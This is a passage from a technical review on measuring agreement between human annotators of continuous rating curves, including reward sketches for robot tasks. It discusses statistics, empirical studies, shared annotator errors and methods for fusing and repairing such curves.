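SDA also has weaknesses, because it gives every step the same weight and ignores the size of each change. A 200-step episode has 199 changes between steps. Suppose two annotators both keep their curves flat for 179 of them, while the arm is idle, and move in opposite directions for the other 20. SDA is (179 − 20)/199, or 0.80, even though the annotators disagreed whenever the arm was moving.

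SDA can even score opposite judgements of a single event slightly higher than identical judgements made a tenth of a second apart. Suppose each annotator's curve is flat except for one jump. If one curve jumps up and the other jumps down at the same step, there is one mismatch and SDA is 0.99. If both jump up but one is a step late, there are two mismatches and SDA is 0.98.

Tiny movements can make SDA too low. If one annotator's curve stays at 0.5 while the other's moves up or down by 0.001 at every step, no change matches and SDA is −1. Rounding the curves or ignoring very small changes would fix this. Upham and McAdams use such a threshold in their own method, where a rating must change by at least 2.5% of the scale within two seconds to count as an event.

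SDA also does not correct for chance. If two unrelated curves each stay flat 90% of the time, rise 5% and fall 5%, their changes match with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, so the expected SDA is 0.63. If unrelated curves never stay flat and rise as often as they fall, the expected SDA is 0. Barthet and colleagues classified annotators as unreliable when their average SDA was below 0, but a fixed cut-off is lenient for recordings in which little happens.

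### Why smooth curves correlate by chance

A correction for chance like the one in Krippendorff's alpha makes unrelated ratings score roughly zero on average. It doesn't show how much scores vary around that average by luck, and for smooth curves they vary a lot. In the extreme case of two sloping straight lines, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, whatever the lines describe. Annotation curves are less extreme, but a slow curve may have only two or three humps in 20 seconds, and these can easily line up with the humps of an unrelated curve.

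The effective sample size expresses this as a number. Let f be the correlation between neighbouring values of a curve, and suppose that it fades geometrically, to f² for values two steps apart, f³ for three, and so on. The variance of the average of n values is then larger than for independent values by a factor of about

1 + 2(f + f² + f³ + …) = (1 + f)/(1 − f).

The n values are therefore worth only

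n(1 − f)/(1 + f)

independent ones for estimating the curve's mean. With 200 steps and f = 0.95, this is 200 × 0.05/1.95, or about 5. Recording twice as often doesn't help. The curve then has 400 values, but the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.975, and the effective sample size is still 5.

For the correlation between two curves, the relevant quantity is the product of their neighbouring-step correlations. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula that the statistician Bartlett published in 1935 for unrelated series:

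n(1 − f₁f₂)/(1 + f₁f₂).

With f₁ = f₂ = 0.95, the 200 steps are equivalent to about 10 independent pairs of values. In a standard test that counts all 200, any correlation beyond about ±0.14 is significant at the 5% level. With 10 pairs, the threshold is about ±0.6. By this estimate, the standard test would find a significant correlation in more than half of all unrelated pairs of such curves.

Afyouni and colleagues show the problem in brain scans. They correlated activity in one region of a resting person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. Only about six of these correlations should be significant by chance. The standard test found about 40, and their corrected test found three.

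Schubert warned of this problem in a 2002 article, but people kept using correlations to test the reliability of music ratings, as Upham (2011) notes in *Quantifying the temporal dynamics of music listening*. Upham compared 40 real collections of ratings with four artificial ones, assembled from unrelated ratings, to see what values the usual statistics take when there is nothing to agree about.

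### Testing against unrelated curves

A good test compares the observed agreement with the agreement between unrelated curves that are equally smooth. Shuffling the order of one curve's values doesn't provide this comparison, because it makes the curve jagged. Jagged curves rarely correlate strongly by chance, so the agreement between almost any two real curves would look statistically significant.

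If two people have annotated many of the same episodes, the simplest way to test for agreement is to mismatch their curves. We calculate the average correlation between the two people's curves for the same episode, then randomly reassign the second person's curves to episodes many times and count how often the average is at least as high. With 20 episodes, there are 20 matched pairs and 380 possible mismatched pairs. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (2022) describes the same idea for biological experiments and suggests using 20 or more trials that don't differ systematically.

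Mismatching is especially useful for progress curves because it accounts for the shape that most of them share. Suppose a robot finishes a stack after 10 seconds in one episode and 15 seconds in another, and each curve climbs steadily until it reaches 1 at the finish, then stays there until the recording ends at 20 seconds. The two curves have a correlation of 0.94, although they describe different episodes. The same correlation between two annotators of one episode would therefore be no evidence that they noticed the same details.

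If successes can be mismatched with failures, annotators can pass the test just by recognising which episodes succeeded. Mismatching successes only with successes, and failures only with failures, tests whether the curves agree on anything beyond whether the episode succeeded.

With only one episode, researchers can shift one curve in time instead. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, cut r steps from both ends of one curve and slide the other past it, from r steps early to r steps late. They count the number of positions, B, in which the correlation is at least as high as in the original position, including the original itself, and calculate

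u = B/(r + 1).

If the curves are unrelated, u is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With r = 19, for example, the original position has to beat all 38 shifted ones for u to be that low. Dividing B by the total number of positions, 39, can give up to twice as many false alarms because neighbouring shifts are nearly identical.

Yuan and Shou's proof requires at least one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 is not stationary. Some researchers wrap the end of the curve round to its beginning to avoid cutting it, but this makes the problem worse by adding a sudden drop from 1 to 0. The shift test is therefore better suited to ratings that fluctuate around a steady level, such as live feedback on a long game, than to sketches of a single stack.

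Lag can also spoil the shift test. If one annotator is consistently a step later than the other, the highest correlation is no longer at the original position, and with r = 19 the result cannot be significant. Yuan and Shou warn against using the same data to choose a correction, because the test would then always find a relationship. The same caution applies to any alignment that maximises agreement. In a mismatch test, this is easy to fix by aligning the mismatched pairs in exactly the same way as the matched ones.

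### Choosing a statistic for reward labels

The right statistic depends on what the reward model will learn from the curves. Whichever one they choose, researchers should report the number of annotators and the score unrelated curves would get, because labels such as "good" or "substantial" don't mean the same thing for every statistic.

| Question about the labels | Suitable statistic | Main caution |
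|---|---|---|
| Can one person's heights replace another's? | Concordance correlation, single-rater ICC for absolute agreement, or Krippendorff's alpha | Low when the behaviour hardly varies |
| Is the average of k people's curves stable? | Cronbach's alpha or average-rater ICC | Applies only to averages of k people |
| Do people rank moments in the same order? | Kendall's tau | Drift lowers it for distant moments |
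| Do people see improvement and decline at the same steps? | SDA, with a minimum size for changes | Flat stretches raise it |
| Do the curves agree on more than success or failure? | Any of these, compared with mismatched curves from episodes with the same outcome | Needs many comparable episodes |

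## How far annotators agree in practice

### Emotion ratings by trained annotators

Six trained students traced emotions in short video clips, and their curves correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6 on average, depending on the emotion. The clips, which averaged about eight seconds, came from two French studies of people doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. For THERADIA, Fournier and colleagues used 2,735 clips of older adults. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 1,496 clips of young adults. After tracing each quality, the students also gave it a single value for the whole clip. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between annotators, calculated per clip.

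| Quality rated | Older adults, curve | Older adults, summary | Young adults, curve | Young adults, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.381 | 0.248 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| Coping | 0.586 | 0.679 | 0.506 | 0.428 |
| Goal conduciveness | 0.602 | 0.695 | 0.566 | 0.490 |
| Pleasantness | 0.588 | 0.662 | 0.562 | 0.459 |
| Novelty | 0.307 | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.275 |

For the older adults, the students agreed more on summary values than on curves for every quality except arousal. Fournier and colleagues had expected this, since a curve gives annotators many more ways to differ. But for the young adults, the students agreed more on the curves for all five qualities. When the researchers calculated the correlations per exercise session instead of per clip, agreement was higher on the summary values for the young adults too, except on arousal. So neither kind of rating is clearly more reliable.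 This is a fairly good result for the curves, because differences in lag lower the correlation between curves but hardly affect a summary. However, the summaries weren't independent of the curves, because each student had just seen a graph of their own trace.

Annotators agreed least on arousal and novelty in THERADIA. Fournier and colleagues suggest that arousal hardly varied because the participants were all sitting at a computer. That can't be the whole explanation, since pleasantness ratings varied even less and annotators agreed on them much more. For novelty, they note that strongly unexpected events were rare.

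The correlation between annotators' curves, averaged over the five qualities, is 0.49 in both studies, so about half the variation in one person's labels is peculiar to that person. Having six people trace every clip and averaging their curves gives fairly stable labels, with a reliability of about 0.85 by the formula for Cronbach's alpha.

The same students also chose words such as "frustrated" or "relaxed" for each clip, and they agreed poorly on these sparse labels. A simpler label isn't necessarily more reliable if the judgement behind it is hard. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, agreement between two students on whether a given word applied ranged across words from 51% to 63% for the older adults and from 52% to 70% for the young adults.

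All the students had attended a training session with the researchers and received written definitions of each quality. In THERADIA they worked for at most an hour at a time and updated a tracking table every day. Neither study had an untrained group, so the results don't show how much the training helped.

### Tracking a signal with a known answer

Barthet and colleagues did compare trained and untrained annotators, and began with two one-minute tests that had a correct answer. In one, a green screen became brighter and darker. In the other, a tone rose and fell in pitch while the screen stayed black. Annotators recorded the changes by turning a mouse wheel in RankTrace, the unbounded tool described earlier. Ten of them were researchers or master's students at the University of Malta, all using the same computer in the same room. The others were crowdworkers at home. Barthet and colleagues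 recruited 25 crowdworkers, lost some to missing data and technical problems, and kept the ten who did best on the two tests.

| Statistic | Brightness, trained | Brightness, crowdworkers | Pitch, trained | Pitch, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
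| SDA | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.34 |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same category, corrected for chance. Every statistic except Cronbach's alpha shows a large gap between the groups. With ten annotators, alphas of 0.98 and 0.96 correspond to average correlations of about 0.83 and 0.71 between individuals, so averaging hides most of the difference. Even so, alphas of 0.97 and −0.13 for the same crowdworkers are hard to get from the same rescaled traces. Barthet and colleagues may have prepared the data differently for each statistic, so the exact size of that gap means little.

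The SDA scores compare each annotator with the true signal, and they are low even for the trained group. A score of 0.09 means that the trace and the brightness moved in the same direction in only about 55% of steps. Lag is probably part of the reason, since it lowers SDA at every turning point. If rising, falling and staying flat were equally likely and the two signals unrelated, a third of the steps would match and SDA would be −0.33, so the crowdworkers did no better than chance by this measure.

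Each annotator then rated how engaging 30 one-minute clips of shooter games were, with high engagement defined as tension, excitement and readiness. Because these ratings had no correct answer, Barthet and colleagues compared each person's trace with the median trace of the other four people in the same group who rated the same clips. The average SDA was 0.30 for the trained annotators and −0.26 for the crowdworkers.

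The trained annotators thus agreed better with one another about engagement than with the true brightness of a green screen. This may be because colleagues share a lag and similar habits with the wheel, which make their traces more alike but not more accurate. That seems likelier than engagement being easier to see than brightness.

Barthet and colleagues checked whether the two short tests could identify unreliable annotators in advance. They called an annotator unreliable if the person's average SDA was below 0, and the tests correctly predicted reliability on the game clips for 16 of the 20 people (80%). All ten crowdworkers failed both the tests and the engagement task. The tests were right about only six of the ten trained annotators. Three failed the tests but rated engagement reliably, and one passed but fell just short on engagement. The tests did not pick out the better annotators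 within either group, and simply assuming that trained people are reliable and crowdworkers aren't would have been right for 19 of the 20.

The crowdworkers' engagement scores are also hard to interpret, because each crowdworker was compared with the median of four others. If those four were clicking at random, a careful fifth person would score badly too. Training was also only one of several differences between the groups. The trained annotators had a researcher present to answer their questions, while the crowdworkers used their own equipment at a time and place of their choice.

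Barthet and colleagues recommend testing both sight and hearing. For trained annotators, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.89, so one test would have been enough. For crowdworkers the correlation was −0.29, perhaps because some had poor speakers or were listening to music. But that correlation wasn't statistically significant. Choosing the ten people with the best average over the two tests also tends to produce a negative correlation, because anyone who did badly on one test must have done well on the other to be chosen.

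### Stable averages from audiences that barely agree

Research on audiences has produced much higher figures. Papastefanou lists studies from the 1940s that split an audience in two and compared the halves' average curves, finding correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. He gives a number for only one retest result, and it is lower. When people watched the same material again a week later, their new curves had an average correlation of 0.53 with their first ones. However, they rated their feelings the first time and the usefulness of the material the second time, so the low figure reflects both unreliability and the change of question.

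Waldvogel and colleagues tested the averages from their three televised debates more thoroughly. They randomly split each audience in half, smoothed each half's total ratings over five seconds and correlated the two curves. Over 1,000 such splits, the average correlation was 0.67 in Schleswig-Holstein, 0.70 in North Rhine-Westphalia and 0.30 in Lower Saxony. They had set 0.6 as the minimum for acceptable reliability and concluded that the data as a whole did not meet it.

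The Lower Saxony debate had the smallest audience (173 people), and viewers there pressed a button once every 38 seconds on average, compared with every 10 and 16 seconds in the other two debates. They were rating the moderators as well as the candidates, which may have been too much to do at once.

Even the better results imply almost no agreement between individual viewers. In Schleswig-Holstein, each half contained about 130 people, and averaging that many ratings cancels most of what is peculiar to each viewer. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, if any two viewers' ratings correlated at only 0.015, the two halves' averages would still correlate at about 0.66, close to the 0.67 that Waldvogel and colleagues found.

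A correlation as low as 0.015 means that an audience curve is evidence about the audience as a whole but almost no evidence about any one member. It doesn't mean that the viewers held opposite views, since most people pressed nothing in most seconds, and two viewers who liked the same answer may have pressed at different moments.

Comparisons of laboratory and home ratings also use averages. Maier, Hampe and Jahn (2016), in *Breaking Out of the Lab*, had one group of young, well-educated voters rate the 2013 German debate in a laboratory and a similar group rate it at home with a phone app that worked like a dial. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. According to Waldvogel and colleagues, the correlations between the groups' curves were above 0.51, and an experiment that randomly assigned people to a physical dial or an on-screen slider in the same setting found a correlation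 of 0.77. The lower figure may reflect the home setting, the device or differences between the people in the 2013 groups, who weren't randomly assigned.

### Carelessness and differences of opinion

Low agreement among viewers of a debate often reflects real differences in opinion rather than random button presses. Waldvogel and colleagues added up each viewer's ratings of the two candidates and used the totals to predict whether the viewer supported the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats. They fitted the prediction rule to half of the two parties' supporters and tested it on the other half. It was right for 79% in Schleswig-Holstein, 89% in North Rhine-Westphalia and 85% in Lower Saxony, compared with 54%, 78% and 57% for always guessing the larger party.

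Argyle, Eidelman and Resnik (2021) used such disagreement to estimate where people stood on an ideological scale, based on their live reactions to statements in the 2012 US presidential debates. For moderates and people with little interest in politics, these estimates were better than those from survey answers. Averaging the reactions over all viewers would have removed the differences the study measured.

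Waldvogel and colleagues report Cronbach's alphas between 0.90 and 0.96 for individual viewers' ratings, but these measure consistency across a candidate's speaking turns, not agreement between viewers. Alpha is high if viewers who like a candidate in one turn also like the candidate in the others. Loyal supporters would produce that result without listening closely, and Waldvogel and colleagues acknowledge that high consistency may mean the ratings respond little to what the candidates say. There were up to 42 turns, and with that many, an average correlation of 0.087 between turns is enough for an alpha of 0.8.

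Interest in politics could make some viewers more careful than others. *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement on the Reliability and Validity*, a study of 5,660 people during the 2017 German election campaign, found that political involvement systematically affected data quality, but not enough to bring it below the usual standards.

With only a few annotators, the simplest way to separate carelessness from opinion is to have each person annotate some recordings twice. Careless people disagree with themselves as well as with others, while people with a settled view repeat it. A standard correction in psychological testing puts a number on this:

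corrected agreement = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB).

Here r_AB is the correlation between annotators A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between each person's own two attempts. Suppose r_AB is 0.45. If both people match their own earlier curves at only 0.5, the corrected agreement is 0.9. They mostly see the same thing but record it inconsistently, so more annotators or better instruments would help. If both match their own curves at 0.9, the corrected agreement is 0.5. They judge the behaviour differently, and averaging their curves would produce a compromise that represents neither person's view.

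The correction is inaccurate when annotators remember their first curve and reproduce it, because this makes self-agreement too high. It also wrongly counts a steady habit, such as always reacting three seconds late, as a difference of opinion. Researchers should therefore wait some days before collecting the second curve, and adjust for lag before applying the correction.

Annotators may also disagree because they are rating different things. Waldvogel and colleagues, who asked viewers only for their general impression of each candidate, suspect that some rated likeability and others competence. Similarly, some of the dog trainers described earlier rated the dog's moves and others its position. Annotators can draw different curves for this reason even if they are careful, repeat their own ratings perfectly and want the same outcome. More precise instructions should reduce this kind of disagreement,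 but they can't resolve disagreement about which candidate deserves to win.

### Robot progress and sketched rewards

Annotators would probably agree more on reward curves for most robot tasks than on ratings of emotions or politicians, because nearly everyone agrees on what, for example, a finished stack looks like. Cabi and colleagues report that annotators largely agree on which moments of an episode are better than others but use the overall scale inconsistently, though they give no figure for either finding. Most progress curves have the same rising shape, so a figure for agreement on order alone would also need to be compared with the agreement between curves from mismatched episodes.

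*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports less success with a similar sketching interface. Its annotators judged language games, in which one player sets a task in words and another tries to carry it out. Graded curves were slow to draw and hard to keep consistent across tasks and annotators, so the researchers asked for only a small spike in the green success zone at the moment when the player solved the task. This paper also gives no agreement figure. The difference in results may be due to the tasks. Annotators who sketch hundreds of stacking episodes can settle on what "half done" means, but they have to decide again each time if every episode has a new instruction.

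As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a figure for how closely two people's independently sketched reward curves match. Recent robotics papers check their human labels in other ways. *ARM* (2026), for example, had five annotators test a scheme for marking behaviour as progress, no change or regress, and compared labelling speed and the shape of the resulting curves.

In *Grana*, annotators labelled robot trajectories in several ways, and two other people together reviewed each annotation. The reviewers accepted 96% of the annotations that only divided the episode into subtasks, 90% of those that also judged the quality of the robot's actions, and 76% of those that scored progress directly with numbers. Direct scores were the hardest to get right. But acceptance is a weaker test than agreement, because a reviewer may accept a curve that looks reasonable even if they would have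 drawn a different one.

Agreement is high when people judge outcomes or choose from a fixed list. In *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 1,000 robot episodes as success or failure and matched the original label in 95.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.91 if half the episodes were successes. If only one in ten was, two people would match 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.74. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) reports 92.5% agreement between two people who independently annotated robot failures with a set vocabulary. In *Event2Reward*, where a language model drafted the annotations and people checked them, the main type of event matched in 87.6% of 8,146 cases. The paper notes that this doesn't establish agreement on where events begin and end, which dense labels need.

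These percentages can't be compared with the correlations for emotion curves, but they suggest that people agree on whether a robot succeeded and largely on what went wrong. People seem less likely to agree on how much a firm grasp is worth relative to a finished stack, because the video doesn't determine that.

A written scoring rule can limit how much annotators disagree. In *ACAP* (2026), annotators step through the frames and mark when the robot first reaches each milestone, and the instructions fix the score for each one. If the task is to put four flowers in a vase, each flower released in the vase adds 25%. Two annotators who follow this rule can differ only on the timing and on any intermediate scores they add. Their agreement comes partly from the rule, so it is no evidence that each flower is a quarter of the task, since the last flower may be much harder to fit in than the first.

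Careless sketches remain a problem even with clear rules. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a way to find them without a second annotator. The researchers trained a small reward model on all the sketches and sorted the sketches by how badly the model fitted them. Those with the worst fit tended to have significant faults. The researchers corrected these, retrained the model and sorted again, until they found no more problems. They also looked for warning signs such as curves that stayed close to zero throughout.

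This catches slips efficiently, but the model may also fit a sketch badly because the episode is unusual, or because one annotator penalises rough handling of the objects that the others ignore. If the researchers "correct" that person's curves, the data become more consistent but lose the only record of the objection. Before changing a suspicious sketch, they could ask the same annotator to draw the episode again without seeing the first attempt. The annotator should repeat a considered judgement but not a slip.

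## Errors that annotators share, and methods for repairing them

Agreement between annotators cannot rule out a mistake that they all make. For example, a camera angle may make the gripper seem to touch the green object half a second before it does, so that everyone raises the line too early. We can write each annotator's rating as

y = x + c + e,

where x is the true quality at that moment, c is the error that all the annotators share, and e is the error peculiar to one person. Averaging many people's curves reduces e, if these errors are independent, but leaves c at its full size. Agreement statistics count c as part of the signal, because every curve contains it.

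*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly warns that errors in text labels can bias a study's results even when agreement is high. To measure the shared error in a curve, researchers need a recording for which they already know x.

### Tracking a green screen

Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018), in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations*, collected annotations of a signal whose true value was known. They filled a screen with green and varied its intensity between 0 and 1 while ten people moved a slider to match the intensity they saw. Because the right answer did not depend on opinion, the errors had to come from perceiving the colour, judging it against the scale or operating the slider.

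Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019) reused the data in *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, where they count nine annotators instead of ten and describe the two videos. Task A lasted 267 seconds and included stretches of constant colour and some very brief extremes. Task B lasted 178 seconds, and its colour never stayed constant.

The annotators followed the rises and falls well, but they pushed the slider past the right value when the colour changed. They also moved the slider while the colour was constant. Booth and Narayanan suspect that people do this to make a late correction after noticing that their setting is off. Both errors appeared in many of the individual curves, so averaging could not remove them. People also gave the same shade different values at different times in the video.

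In a robot episode, an annotator's late correction could look like a setback. Suppose a grasp raises the true progress from 0.2 to 0.5, but the annotators raise their progress rating to 0.6 and then lower it to 0.5 over the next two seconds. If the reward is the change in progress, the robot earns 0.4 for the grasp instead of 0.3, then loses 0.1 while holding the object steadily.

These errors did not show up as disagreement between annotators. *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.97 for the average of the ten curves. If the true intensity had been the only thing the curves had in common, their average would have correlated with it at √0.97, or about 0.985. The actual correlation in task A was 0.906, even after time alignment.

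Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of how much error the annotators shared. If 0.97 is the right figure for task A, individual errors make up about 3% of the average curve's variance. The true intensity accounts for 82% (0.906²), which leaves about 15% for shared error, including any delay that the alignment missed. Adding more annotators with the same habits could raise the correlation to only about 0.92. In task B, where the correlation was 0.969, the same calculation gives a shared error of about 3%, so its size depends heavily on what people are tracking.

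Booth and Narayanan's *Fifty Shades of Green* presents evidence that monotonic functions can describe annotators' perceptual distortions. But fixed monotonic distortions can't explain all of the error. If they did, the average curve would rank every pair of moments in the true order, and Kendall's tau between the curve and the truth would be 1. In task B it was 0.855, so about 7% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Either people's scales shifted during the video or some lag remained.

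Shared errors can also come from perception. A more saturated colour looks brighter even when its brightness is the same (the Helmholtz–Kohlrausch effect). Ramakrishna and colleagues had crowd workers rate the saturation and brightness of single-colour images. When only saturation varied, a model that used both sets of ratings estimated saturation better than one that used only the saturation ratings, because the illusion made the brightness ratings depend on saturation. When only brightness varied, using both sets made the estimates worse. Researchers can therefore make use of a shared illusion, but only if they know about it and collect ratings of a second quality that the illusion affects.

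### How short events get flattened

Some smoothing happens while people record their curves. Mundnich and colleagues note that mice, joysticks and rating interfaces act as low-pass filters, which let slow changes through and weaken fast ones.

Researchers often smooth the curves again afterwards. Metallinou and Narayanan (2013), in *Annotation and Processing of Continuous Emotional Attributes*, had psychology students trace the emotions of actors in theatrical improvisations, then filtered the curves to remove fast wobbles. When they also averaged the filtered curves over three-second windows, the mean correlation between annotators rose only slightly, for example from 0.60 to 0.63 for how activated an actor seemed. The first filter had apparently removed most of the noise. Smoothing probably loses little information about slow emotions, but it could erase a robot's slip. If researchers keep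 one value per second, a slip that lasts 0.2 seconds will fall between two samples four times in five.

Averaging within short frames has a similar effect. For a dataset of group conversations, *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026) averages five annotators' labels over one-second frames, using the fraction of the frame that each person assigned to an emotion. A value of 0.6 can mean that the annotators disagreed, with only three seeing the emotion throughout the second, or that all five saw it for 0.6 seconds, which is only a matter of timing. These cases would call for different responses.

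Averaging across people flattens events even when each person's curve is sharp. Suppose an object wobbles for one second, from t = 0 to t = 1. Each annotator marks it with a pulse of height 1 that lasts exactly one second, but their lags are spread evenly between 1 and 4 seconds. At time t, the average equals the share of annotators whose pulse is under way, which are those with a lag between t − 1 and t:

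| Time (seconds) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all curves | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The result is a bump four seconds wide and a third as high as any annotator's pulse. Moving it 2.5 seconds earlier, to allow for the average lag, centres it on the wobble but doesn't restore the pulse's shape. A three-second averaging window widens and flattens a single annotator's pulse in exactly the same way.

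If the object wobbles again after a one-second pause, the two bumps overlap. Their sum has a single peak of 2/3, which the 2.5-second correction moves to the middle of the pause. The average is then highest when the object is still, although every annotator marked two separate wobbles. Correcting each person's lag before averaging avoids this, provided the lag is the same for both wobbles.

### Averages, weights and statistical models

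Fusion combines several annotators' curves into one reference curve, and each method depends on an assumption about their errors. Simple averaging works well if the errors are independent and cancel out. It also weights all annotators equally, which Ramakrishna and colleagues consider unrealistic for crowd workers.

One alternative is to leave out annotators who disagree with the rest. Metallinou and Narayanan had three or four people rate each actor's performance and kept only those whose curve correlated above 0.45 with at least one other person's. Of 100 performances, 80 had at least two annotators who met this threshold for activation, 84 for how positive the emotion was and 73 for dominance. They report correlations of about 0.6, but only among the annotators they kept, so these correlations overstate how well the whole group agreed.

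Another is to keep everyone but give more weight to people who agree with the others:

fused curve(t) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is annotator i's curve and wᵢ depends on how well it correlates with the other curves. *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress* (2021) uses a version of this method that aligns the curves first. Weighting assumes that the people who agree most are the most accurate, which is reasonable for careless annotators but wrong for shared errors.

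Suppose the correct progress curve is x, but two of three annotators mistake the arm's speed for progress and both draw x + c. The third draws x. If c has the same variance as x and is uncorrelated with it, the first two curves have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0.71 with the third. Weighting each annotator by their average correlation with the other two gives weights of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.71. A simple average keeps 67% of the shared error c, and the weighted average keeps 71%. Dropping the annotator who agrees least with the others would keep 100%.

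Agreement also can't be used to rank two annotators, because each agrees with the other equally well. The stress study had only two annotators and included bodily signals in the fusion as if they were additional annotators. An annotator whose curve resembled those signals would get more weight, even if the signals were a poor guide to arousal.

Metallinou and Narayanan suggest giving more weight to annotators who rate the same recording more consistently. Their annotators rated some recordings more than once, and for all but one annotator, the average Cronbach's alpha across these repeated ratings was between 0.8 and 0.9. But people can repeat an error as consistently as a correct judgement, and these annotators repeated ratings partly to learn the software and refine their curves.

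Statistical models can also estimate how each annotator distorts the true values. The model by Gupta and colleagues, which Ramakrishna and colleagues extended, starts with a guess at the true values and uses it to estimate each annotator's filter (their delay and rescaling). It then uses the filters to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This can correct for a slow or cautious annotator.

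The model assumes, however, that the annotators' remaining errors are independent once the true value is known, so if everyone overshoots after a sudden change, it will tend to treat the overshoot as real. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption in its method for correcting labels from two coders, which requires that the errors come from mistakes or inattention and be unrelated to the content.

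Some methods also use features of the recording. The statistical models above assume that the true values follow these features, apart from random noise. *SEWA DB* (2019), a collection of emotion recordings, warped annotators' joystick curves to correlate as strongly as possible with one another and with measurements of the sound and picture. Because the features don't come from the annotators, they could in principle correct a shared error, but there is the risk described earlier that the labels follow the features instead of human judgement.

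### Repairing levels with comparisons

Booth and Narayanan's repair method is based on the finding that people mark rises and falls more reliably than levels. It takes the timing of changes from the original curves and the levels from new judgements. The full method, from their 2024 paper, has six steps.

After time alignment, the method first scores every pair of curves by SDA, which depends only on whether the two curves rise, fall or stay flat together. A clustering algorithm then divides the annotators into two groups, and the method keeps the group with the higher average SDA.

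Second, it approximates each remaining curve by a trapezoidal signal, in which flat lines alternate with sloping ones. Too few lines would miss real changes, and too many would copy the wobbles. To choose the number, a person counts the curve's peaks, valleys, plateaus and trends, and the program tries numbers within about 20% of that count. Starting from the lowest, it looks for the first peak in the SDA between the approximation and the original, then continues to the next peak in Kendall's tau in case the first choice was too simple. One of the film curves ended up with 14 lines. An earlier version used a general denoising technique for this step, but the trapezoidal method gives equally good results and is easier to tune, according to *Trapezoidal Segmented Regression* (Booth and Narayanan, 2019).

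Third, each annotator's curve counts at every moment as +1 if it is rising, −1 if it is falling and 0 if it is flat, and the most common value becomes the combined result. If three of five curves are flat while one rises and one falls, the result is 0.

Fourth, the method cuts an excerpt from the recording for each stretch that is flat according to the vote. New annotators watch these excerpts two at a time and choose the one with less of the quality being rated.

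Fifth, an algorithm places all the excerpts on a line so that their positions match as many of these choices as possible. It was designed for triplets, statements that one item is more similar to a second than to a third. Booth and Narayanan therefore add an imaginary excerpt that ranks below all the others. The answer "J is less violent than K" then becomes "the imaginary excerpt is more similar to J than to K".

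Finally, the method gives each flat stretch the height of its excerpt on that line and joins neighbouring stretches with straight slopes.

The comparisons can repair shared errors because they are new evidence. Suppose annotators gave a firm grasp 0.5 in one robot episode and an equally firm grasp 0.7 in another. People who see the two excerpts together should choose each about half the time, so the algorithm will give them nearly the same value. Comparisons can also help when most annotators overshoot a level and correct it at the same time. The vote may then wrongly split one constant stretch in two, but people comparing the two parts should judge them alike.

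The repair doesn't correct a lag that all the annotators share, because the vote sets the boundaries of every excerpt. If everyone is two seconds late, the excerpt for the firm grasp starts two seconds after the gripper closes and continues for two seconds after the object slips out, so the new annotators would compare the wrong footage. They would also be misled by the same camera angle as the original annotators. Very brief events may disappear if the annotators' curves don't level off at the same moment.

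### Results on the known signal

The table shows how closely several methods recovered the true intensity of the green screen, measured by Pearson's correlation.

| Method | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned average | 0.906 | 0.969 |
| Statistical model of each annotator | 0.903 | 0.975 |
| Average repaired with triplet comparisons | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Repair with trapezoids and voting | 0.96 | 0.96 |
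| Triplet comparisons only | 0.975 | 0.971 |

In the original version of the repair, Booth and colleagues averaged the curves first, then adjusted the average using triplet comparisons of its nearly constant stretches. In task A, this cut the share of variance unexplained by the true signal from 18% to 6.5%, but it didn't improve the ranking of moments (Spearman's correlation fell slightly, from 0.946 to 0.939). In task B, every measure improved.

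The later version, in which annotators vote on trends, helped in task A but not in task B, plausibly because the method relies on flat stretches and the colour in task B never stayed constant. Robot tasks such as stacking should suit it better, because the arm often waits or holds an object. A task with steady progress, however, may leave few useful excerpts.

The statistical model did no better than the aligned average in task A, as we would expect if the main problem was shared annotator error. Mundnich and colleagues suggest that the model did well in task B because its filters suit a smooth signal.

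Mundnich and colleagues also tried collecting annotations without curves. They took one frame per second and showed crowd workers three frames at a time, asking which of two shades was closer to a reference shade. Workers answered about 12% of the questions wrongly in task A and 18% in task B, but a wrong answer does little harm when thousands of other answers constrain the same frames. Workers didn't have to react in real time, so the method had no lag and preserved sharp changes.

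The comparisons were expensive: Task A took 47,052 of them at two cents each, or about $940 for four and a half minutes of video. Ten people can watch that video in a combined 45 minutes. Single frames also may not show whether a robot is moving towards an object or away from it, though they are enough to judge a colour.

### The film-violence study

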